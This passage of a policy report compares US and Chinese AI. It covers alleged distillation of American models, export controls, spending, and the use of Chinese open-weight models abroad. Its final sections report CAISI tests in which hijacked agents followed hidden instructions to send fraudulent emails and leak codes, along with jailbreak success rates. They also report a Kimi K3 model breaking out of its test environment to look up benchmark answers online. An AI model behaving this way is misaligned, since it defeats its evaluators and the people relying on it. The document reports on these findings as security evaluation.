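The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so their totals can't be added. DeepSeek's figure for two weeks in July is about 80 times the one Anthropic gave in February. The companies may have sent far more requests, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising them.

On 30 September, OpenAI accused people working for Moonshot of running part of a campaign to extract the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's models write before they answer. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July and stopped the campaign on 28 July, when the number of users had reached 15,000 (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*).

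The US government made the broadest claim in a joint advisory published on 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, and said DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure was misleading because it leaves out the cost of the extracted data.

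### The evidence and the Chinese replies

Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from network addresses, the technical details attached to requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

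These claims are specific, but Anthropic has not published the underlying records. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, describes the counts as companies' allegations that nobody has independently verified. According to Johnson, OpenAI cited security reasons for giving no technical evidence when it named Moonshot. Both companies compete with the laboratories they accuse, and Anthropic also campaigns for chip export controls. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's February announcement argued for those controls.

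The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used for V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but eight of them came out after R1. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, so the agencies may mean later versions. That would still not explain why the list includes GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025.

The agencies' claim that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 has some support. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports one distillation case involving the company's most capable classes of model, Fable and Mythos. But the agencies may have relied on Anthropic for that information. In July, researchers told Shen (*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026) that the claims about Kimi K3 lacked evidence, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

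The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* in February. Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's questions about Kimi K3 in July.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied to the American agencies on 9 September. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that China would take countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry's defence of distillation in general does not address whether Chinese companies used false accounts or broke the terms of service.

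### What DeepSeek has disclosed about its data

DeepSeek's reports describe training data generated by its own models. According to the V3 report, the company used about 1.5 million examples to teach V3 to follow instructions. An internal R1-type model produced the reasoning examples, and the older DeepSeek-V2.5 generated most of the others, which people then checked.

In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add synthetic data in the last stage of V3's pretraining, but acknowledges that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. When V3 first appeared, it sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. Either accidental training on such answers or deliberate distillation could explain this.

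R1's main advance probably depended little on distillation, because it came mostly from reinforcement learning and OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning. DeepSeek has not given a comparable account of whether its 2026 models were trained on the outputs of American models.

### How much distillation can explain

Distillation transfers reasoning and coding skills well, especially when the student model sees the teacher's full reasoning. Anthropic trained one student on the complete reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. The first solved 80.4% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified and the second 71.8%, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026). OpenAI found a similar advantage for full reasoning in coding and defensive security work, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026). Neither comparison measures how well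 a student would perform without any distillation.

Distillation transfers broad knowledge less well. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. The models copied its confident style and impressed human raters, but gained little factual accuracy and improved mainly on tasks like those in the training examples. Reasoning data has since made distillation more powerful, but the student must still be built on a strong pretrained model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American companies' industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, says the result depends on the compute available for training as well as on the number of outputs.

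The alleged exchanges would provide little data compared with pretraining, but a lot compared with post-training. At 5,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in July would total about 60 billion tokens, or 0.13% of the 45 trillion used to pretrain V4.1 Flash. But 12.1 million is eight times the number of examples DeepSeek used to teach V3 to follow instructions. Distillation on this scale could therefore make a large difference to how a model reasons, writes code and uses tools, but it could not supply the pretrained model or DeepSeek's methods for saving memory and computation.

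The gap hasn't closely followed the alleged campaigns. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, according to SCSP. It then grew to about 9 by November 2025, although the agencies say distillation continued throughout that year. This makes it hard to treat distillation as the main cause of the narrowing, but it doesn't prove that distillation had little effect, because earlier distillation may have escaped notice and American progress may have sped up.

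Kimi K3 also came first on a coding leaderboard run by the voting website Arena, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that the result challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance only by learning from American ones. A model trained only to imitate one other model would not normally overtake it. But a developer can combine training on the outputs of several models with its own reinforcement learning, and Kimi K3 remained well behind in hacking tests.

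Chinese laboratories would probably stay fairly close even without distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes other ways ideas spread, such as job changes, informal conversations and reconstruction from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) sees a more limited role for distillation than the American agencies do, arguing that it helps China remain "an even faster follower".

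### Tighter policing since September 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now make the reasoning of their newest models harder to extract and close suspicious accounts faster. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that these measures reduced the amount of data that distillers obtained from Claude by 90% to 99%. In November, OpenAI reported that in its own tests, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra, down from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra.

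Anthropic's estimate can't include distillation it didn't notice. 许 reported that the company also warned that distillers could move to less protected models, so one company's defences may only shift the problem. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) doubted in July that the United States could stop the practice.

The defences also have drawbacks for the American companies. Anthropic says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and that its filters block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. O’Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it to notice when an AI agent is going wrong.

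The US government has so far relied mainly on advice. The September advisory recommends that companies monitor unusual use, share information and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. *Antidistillation Sampling* describes one way to alter answers so that a teacher model's reasoning harms a student model trained on it, while the teacher's own accuracy stays about the same. Chinese researchers say the newest American models already give suspicious accounts weaker answers (Parekh, 2026, *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*). In June, export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*), and the advisory did not change that.

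### The nine-month estimate

DeepSeek researchers estimated in October 2026 that the American lead could grow to nine months, from about three to six, if Chinese companies could no longer distil American models at all. The Information reported the estimate in its November article *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*, which Parekh summarised. It comes from internal discussions at DeepSeek, which has not published it or explained how the researchers arrived at it.

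The estimate implies that distillation is worth three to six months of progress. If the compute needed to reach the frontier quadruples each year, as in the earlier examples, that equals having 1.4 to 2 times as much compute. By the same method, losing all the computing power it rents abroad would set China back a little over two months. The effects of losing both can't simply be added, because a laboratory with less compute may depend more on distillation.

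The estimate supports the American claim that distillation matters, and it comes from people with no obvious reason to exaggerate their dependence on distillation. It implies that Chinese models would still be less than a year behind without it. The nine-month figure is not directly comparable with CAISI's eight months for V4 Pro, because DeepSeek put that model's lag at only three to six months.

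Chinese models developed entirely after September 2026 will provide a better test. Even if the lag grew, it would be hard to attribute the change to the new defences alone, because Washington restricted remote access to chips two months later.

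## What each government is trying to achieve

The Chinese government mainly wants AI in use throughout the economy, built on technology that no foreign government can cut off. The US government wants American companies to keep building the most capable models. It spent 2025 removing rules that might slow those companies down, but in June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models for more than two weeks.

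### China's plans

In its New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, set goals for the country to keep pace with the world's best by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its target for the core AI industry was 150 billion yuan in 2020, rising to 1 trillion yuan in 2030.

China's State Council wants smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It set these targets in its AI Plus initiative of August 2025 but did not say how officials should measure the rate. The initiative covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation.

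China's current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, gives priority to "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world, according to Chan's testimony to a committee of the US Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). The plan also calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, above all in semiconductors.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, explained on 3 November 2026 how it intends to spread AI through the economy. It will start with dangerous or tedious work such as mining, working at height and disaster relief, 财经网 reported. It is also setting up national pilot bases to supply companies in manufacturing, energy, transport, medicine and other industries with computing power, models and data. A small manufacturer could then try AI without first building a data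 centre or hiring a research team.

Since 2022, the Chinese state has also steered data centres from the crowded east coast to regions with cheap electricity, such as Inner Mongolia, under a programme called East Data, West Computing. *China's AI takes off* (2026) describes this programme and China Computing Net, a planned national network of computing centres, as the base of the country's AI industry.

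The NDRC said in July that China's computing capacity for AI in June 2026 was 2.8 times what it had been a year earlier. It cited an estimate that the computing network would attract 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment by 2030. Now Finance's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reports that the agency's spokesman, Jiang Yi, also warned against everyone rushing in at once. Local governments had earlier built data centres that struggled to find customers.

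### China's rules for public chatbots

A Chinese developer needs official clearance before it offers a chatbot to the public. It must assess the service's security, file details of its algorithm and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. These rules took effect in August 2023 and exempt research and systems that a company uses only internally. Baidu introduced Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August.

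A chatbot's answers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not encourage subversion or separatism. A technical standard published in 2024 sets out a test for these broad demands. The developer prepares at least 2,000 questions, and testers check a sample of at least 1,000 answers, of which 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but it may refuse no more than 5% of a set of permitted questions about subjects such as China's political system and history. The 5% limit prevents a developer from passing by making the model refuse every sensitive question.

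These rules deal mainly with what a chatbot tells the public, much less with dangerous abilities such as hacking. China has no national law devoted to AI as a whole. At the November press conference, NDRC official Wang Ruomeng promised to speed up work on one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). He also promised laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, with safety standards covering a system's whole life cycle.

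Wang's statement goes further than the existing chatbot rules, but it gives no date. The State Council put a draft AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023 and 2024 but not in 2025, so the promise is weak evidence that a law is close. Meanwhile, ministries regulate through narrower measures. China had drawn up nearly 200 key AI standards by August 2026 (闫, 2026, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*), and several cities were organising ethics reviews.

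### What the Chinese state decides and what companies decide

The Chinese government chooses which uses of AI to promote, what chatbots may tell the public and where large computing centres should go. It also pushes companies to buy Chinese chips. Companies decide how to design their models, whether to publish the weights and how much to spend on reaching the frontier.

Baidu and DeepSeek show that companies can make many of their own decisions. Baidu kept its flagship models closed for years while DeepSeek gave its models away, and Baidu limited its spending even as the government called for faster progress. Liang Wenfeng kept control of DeepSeek after state-backed investors bought in. But regulators can still overrule a company, as they did when they made Moonshot unwind its overseas holding company.

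The Chinese government often endorses what companies have already achieved. In July 2026 the NDRC praised DeepSeek and Moonshot for releasing open models with more than a trillion parameters, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). The commission then named its own research priorities, which included training methods, efficient inference and AI agents. Both companies were already working on much the same subjects.

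### American policy before June 2026

In January 2025, at the start of his second term, President Trump repealed an order by President Biden that required frontier developers to share safety test results with the government. Trump argued that such requirements would slow innovation and cause the country to lose its lead over China, according to *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026).

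The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". It proposes more than 90 federal actions, grouped under faster innovation, more infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The government would make it easier to build data centres and power plants, encourage American open-weight models, sell complete packages of American AI technology to allies and enforce chip controls more strictly. CAISI would also check frontier models for national security risks.

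In December 2025 Trump signed an order meant to pre-empt or penalise state AI laws that he considered burdensome, and justified it by the need to win the AI race, according to the law firm DWT (2025). The order set up a group in the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money, but it could not itself repeal a state law.

### The executive order of June 2026

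The administration's approach began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious software flaws. A draft order would have required a 90-day government review before models were released. Trump rejected it on 21 May because he feared it would weaken America's lead in AI, according to The Next Web.

He signed a milder version on 2 June (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

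The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or advance approval for releasing a model. This disclaimer did not remove any power the government already had under other laws.

### How export controls took two models offline

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement applied in the United States and abroad, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within hours because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

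David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The records needed to settle the dispute are not public.

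The letter rested on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when a product might reach a military intelligence service in a country such as China or Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking ability gives that concern some factual basis, but finds no precedent for restricting every foreigner in the world on that basis.

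The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export. BIS had held since 2009 that remote computing was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give BIS the power to treat it as one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the letter set aside.

On 26 June the department let selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. DW reported that it then lifted the controls entirely, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

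### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare. He had made the argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. The government now decides what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when it may be released to the public. Developers can refuse to take part, but they have seen what happened to Anthropic.

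OpenAI's next release supports his argument. On 26 June the company limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, made clear he had wanted a general release. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

Only Anthropic faced a legal requirement, however, and it covered two models for less than three weeks. OpenAI agreed to a request. The claim that the system binds every frontier developer depends on how strong the implied threat is. If a company released a powerful model against the government's wishes and went unpunished, that claim would be much weaker. The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot check which models it covers or what a developer must do.

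The description of the June order as involuntary licensing in practice has support across party lines. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes it that way. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* instead presents the order as consistent with the administration's longstanding preference for broad executive discretion over ordinary rules. The two views are compatible, since officials can exercise that discretion by deciding model by model what may be released.

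Officials in both countries can delay a new model. Chinese regulators mainly check its political content, using published criteria, while the American government mainly checks its hacking ability, using a classified test.

### Whether both countries pursue the same goal

Many American AI companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do any mental work a person can do. American politicians often assume that China is racing towards the same goal. Chan disagreed in the podcast he recorded for Brookings in June 2026, describing China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders believe in AI but are not fixated on AGI.

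Chan argues that China is running several races at once. Its companies are trying to get more out of limited computing power, and its government wants AI used in hospitals, factories and public services. The government also wants China to lead in robotics, where it can draw on its large electronics and battery industries, and to become self-sufficient in chips.

The evidence that these priorities have put China ahead is mixed. China had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation in 2024 and the United States had 393,700, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. But a factory robot may only repeat a programmed movement, so the count is weak evidence of progress in AI. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, while Chan considers the American companies Waymo and Tesla the leaders in self-driving technology. Businesses use AI at nearly the same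 rate in both countries. In a McKinsey survey that CSIS cites, 56% of organisations in Greater China and 57% in North America used it.

Several Chinese companies aim to build AGI. DeepSeek's report on V3 calls it the company's "ultimate goal", and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that Alibaba wants to go beyond AGI and build AI that surpasses humans. Chan acknowledges that both companies talk about AGI but regards them as exceptions. They are important ones, because DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the few Chinese companies that could plausibly build AGI.

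The Chinese leadership's statements are harder to interpret. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能. This is the standard Chinese translation of AGI, but officials also use it for general-purpose systems such as today's large language models. Most AI Plus targets concern the use of AI, and none sets a date for human-level AI.

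Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 chips suggest that it expects a long competition and fears dependence on an American supplier. A government that expected AGI to decide the rivalry within two or three years would probably have let in as many chips as it could get. China's focus on efficiency is only weak evidence about its goals, because its companies are short of chips and would have to economise whatever they wanted to build.

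The US government's goals also differ from those of American companies. The Action Plan promotes robotics, manufacturing and the use of AI in industry and government, but does not make AGI a national target. R. David Edelman, Chan's fellow guest on the podcast, thinks people in Washington often talk of a race to justify policies after the fact. He considers the idea more deeply rooted in China's politics and economy.

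The two governments want many of the same things, including economic growth, military strength and independence from each other. They differ most in how much their plans depend on building the most capable model first. American policy protects a lead that private companies have bet enormous sums on, while Chinese policy would still bring large benefits if the best Chinese model stayed some months behind. China's approach will look like a serious mistake if AGI arrives soon and gives its first owner a lasting advantage, but China will have lost little by coming second if AGI's benefits depend mostly on how widely people use it.

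### How much each country spends

American technology companies spend far more on AI than their Chinese competitors. Chan put Microsoft's capital spending on AI at about $80 billion in 2025, while Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion across three years. He also cited a Reuters report on an estimate by the investment firm Bridgewater that Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Meta planned to spend about $650 billion between them in 2026. He expected American spending on data centres and computing equipment to reach at least $1 trillion in 2027.

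The Chinese state supplies more of the money directly than the US government, which helps mostly through tax relief, faster permits and subsidies for chip factories. Caixin reported in October 2026 that a Chinese national AI fund of 60 billion yuan had invested in its first projects, and that the government had finished distributing 800 billion yuan through a policy finance programme for the digital economy, AI and other fields, up from 500 billion yuan in 2025.

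The table converts yuan to dollars at the November 2026 exchange rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar. The figures for Baidu, Alibaba and the venture capital guidance fund are instead the dollar amounts that Baidu and Chan gave, which are based on earlier exchange rates.

| Spender or programme | Period | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2025 | $80 billion | Capital spending on AI |
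| Four American technology companies | 2026 | $650 billion | Planned spending, mostly on data centres and chips |
| Baidu | 2025 | $1.7 billion | All capital spending |
| Alibaba | Three years | over $53 billion | Planned investment in AI |
| DeepSeek | 2026 | up to $23 billion | Money raised in two rounds, not yet spent |
| China's computing network | 2026–2030 | $600 billion | Estimated new direct investment |
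| China's policy finance programme | 2026 | $120 billion | State finance for AI and many other fields |
| China's national AI fund | Life of the fund | $9 billion | Total size of the fund |
| China's venture capital guidance fund | Life of the fund | $138 billion | State-led fund for several technologies |

The Chinese figures cannot be added together, because the same data centre may receive policy finance and also count towards the estimate for the computing network. The two venture and AI funds will spend their money over many years. The American figure for 2026 includes data centres outside the United States and some equipment that has little to do with AI.

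Even so, the difference is too large for these problems to explain. The estimate for China's computing network averages about $120 billion a year over five years, less than a fifth of what four American companies planned to spend in 2026.

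## Open-weight models abroad and the risks they carry

Chinese developers have won users abroad largely by letting anyone download their models. At least seven developers release highly capable models this way, according to *Red Lines* (2026), an assessment of the risks that Chinese AI poses to American national security. An American company can run such a model on its own machines without paying the developer or sending data to China. But nobody can withdraw a model after people have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards.

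### Why Chinese developers publish weights and most American ones don't

A free download is cheap advertising for a young company with few foreign customers. Open models also let Chinese laboratories enlist developers around the world to test and improve them, Alvin W. Graylin told DW.

Publishing the weights also makes a Chinese model easier to trust. A foreign bank may not want its customers' records on a server in China, where the authorities could demand them. If the bank runs the model itself, the developer never sees the records.

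A shortage of chips has limited how many customers DeepSeek and Moonshot can serve, which gives Chinese companies another reason to release their models' weights. A foreign cloud company that runs one of these models supplies its own chips, but it may also keep all the revenue, so Moonshot has sought revenue-sharing deals. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

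The committee regards open weights as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state investors support several of the developers. But the companies would probably release open weights for commercial reasons anyway, and Baidu's long refusal to publish its flagship models suggests that Beijing did not require companies to do so.

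American developers have more to lose by publishing the weights of their best models. They earn money from subscriptions, business licences and charges per token, DW reported, and any cloud company could then undercut them by offering the same models. They also have more chips to serve customers, and closed weights make misuse easier to stop. Some release weaker open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, which appeared in August 2025.

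### How widely people use Chinese models

No single figure measures how widely an open-weight model is used, because anyone can copy it. The most detailed public counts date from 2025, and the company figures come from the 2026 House investigation.

| Figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 17% Chinese, 15.8% American | Year to August 2025 | Share of downloads of new open models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them |
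| Up nearly 1,000% | January to September 2025 | Downloads of DeepSeek models from sharing sites |
| 97.5 million | First four weeks of DeepSeek V3.1 | Requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models |
| 80,000 a day | 2026 | Exchanges with Airbnb guests and hosts that Chinese models help to handle |
| 25 | 2026 | Chinese model families that DoorDash deployed at a running cost of at least $5,000 each |

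Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face produced the first figure. The second comes from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. An increase of 1,000% means 11 times as many downloads, but DeepSeek was little known abroad before R1.

Download counts are a poor measure of how much open-weight models are used. Airbnb could serve all its customers from one download, while an automated testing system may download the same file hundreds of times. Spending is also a poor measure, because companies that run the models themselves may pay the developers nothing.

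Good Chinese models don't always attract users quickly. CAISI found that a month after Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model had only 10% as many Hugging Face downloads as R1 had at the same point, and less than 5% as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. The gpt-oss figure suggests that American companies can compete in open models when they choose to.

### The House report on American companies

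Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published a joint report on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month investigation. Their staff requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, programming and taking inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

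Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version powers its assistant for guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid no Chinese developer. DoorDash estimated that it could take six months to replace one Chinese model it had built into a larger system.

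The chairs compare these models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress was warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs think AI models could be harder to remove, because anyone can modify a model, rename it and build it into another product.

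The main one of their 12 recommendations is a national effort to build American open-weight models, because they accept that no American developer yet matches the Chinese models' combination of price, performance and flexibility. They also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Suppliers would list the AI models inside their products, and the government would test Chinese models systematically. Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

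Defenders of the companies can answer that the models are cheap and adaptable, and that a copy on an American server need not send anything to China. According to IANS, the committees accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk to user data.

The comparison with Huawei is also imperfect. Network equipment needs updates and repairs from its maker, which gives the maker continuing influence over it. A downloaded model keeps working even if its developer raises prices or Beijing restricts later versions. In this respect the customer is safer than with a closed American model. When Washington imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its users lost access within hours.

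The chairs' concern about hidden behaviour is harder to dismiss, because a company can inspect every parameter in a downloaded model and still not know how it will respond to an unusual request. The danger is greatest when the model works as an agent with access to email, passwords or software.

### Government bans on DeepSeek

Governments began to restrict DeepSeek within days of R1's release. Most were worried about the app and website, which send users' conversations to servers in China.

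| Government | Date | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | Order to stop processing Italian users' data |
| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | Ban for government agencies and critical infrastructure |
| Texas | 31 January 2025 | Ban on state government devices |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Ban on federal government systems and devices |
| South Korea | February to April 2025 | Suspension of new app downloads over privacy violations |
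| Germany | June 2025 | Request by Berlin's data protection commissioner that Apple and Google remove the app |
| Czech Republic | July 2025 | Ban in the state administration |

Several American federal bodies, including the Navy and NASA, also told their staff not to use DeepSeek. In July 2026 Trump went further and threatened to block Chinese models in general, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warned of sanctions. Beijing called the threats "technological bullying", DW reported.

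A ban on DeepSeek's app does little to limit use of the model's weights. A company can build the model into its own product under another name, and a civil servant using that product may not know DeepSeek's model is in it. The House chairs' proposed list of models would directly address this problem.

### CAISI's security and censorship tests of 2025

CAISI published its first large evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared R1, its update R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, so the results apply to the downloaded models, without any filters in DeepSeek's app.

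One group of tests examined agent hijacking. For example, an AI agent reading a user's email to arrange a meeting might encounter a hidden instruction to forward the user's passwords, which a secure agent would ignore. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away login details. V3.1 sent the fraudulent emails in 48% of attempts, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

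CAISI also made openly malicious requests using a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around a model's refusals. For the political tests, it asked 190 open-ended questions and checked the answers for misleading claims that the Chinese Communist Party promotes. The table combines NIST's results with those that Ticong (2025) took from the full evaluation for *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

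| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Following hijackers' instructions, on average | 12 times as likely (R1-0528) | Baseline |
| Trying to send an attacker the user's security codes | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Complying with malicious requests under a jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Repeating misleading party claims, in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% |
| Repeating misleading party claims, in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% |

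The security differences between the DeepSeek and American models are very large, and R1-0528 was the safest of the three DeepSeek models. NIST's headline figure is that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of the Chinese Communist Party's misleading claims as the American models did. The political difference is smaller than this suggests, because V3.1 repeated such claims in only about one in twenty of its English answers.

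Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, used the results to declare that "American AI dominates". Since he has an interest in the results, they are worth confirming independently, which is easier than with a closed model because anyone can run the same weights. But the 2025 results are weak evidence about DeepSeek's current models, which had different post-training.

### What later tests found

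CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro covered only ability and cost. In July, CAISI published security tests that included V4 as a comparison. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better in those tests than the other Chinese models.

CAISI used separate practice cases to choose the most effective of 31 public hijacking attacks for each model. It then hid instructions for four malicious tasks, such as stealing information, in emails, calendar entries or documents. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system kept generating new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood more of them than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The serious weakness CAISI found in DeepSeek's 2025 models is therefore not inherent in Chinese or open-weight models.

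GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even under a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that required building a working attack on browser software, probably because the instructions did not state a malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than V4 and Kimi K2.6. CAISI measured whether the answers were detailed but did not check whether they were correct.

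CAISI's comparison favours closed models in one way, because it tested the American models with their developers' additional filters and the Chinese models without any, as a customer would download them. The comparison is a fair test of what a malicious user can obtain, but it does not reliably show how carefully each developer trained its model.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks when UK AISI and CAISI tested it in July. In August, K3 broke out of a closed test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

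GLM-5.3 was more capable and easy to misuse. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude with its safeguards switched on. They work for a competitor of Z.ai, but the security company Irregular also found reasons for concern. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an openly available model, and repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests.

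Censorship depends strongly on language. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions, so these percentages are not comparable with those for V3.1. Chinese rules on chatbots probably explain much of the pattern, since developers have to make their models acceptable mainly to Chinese regulators and users.

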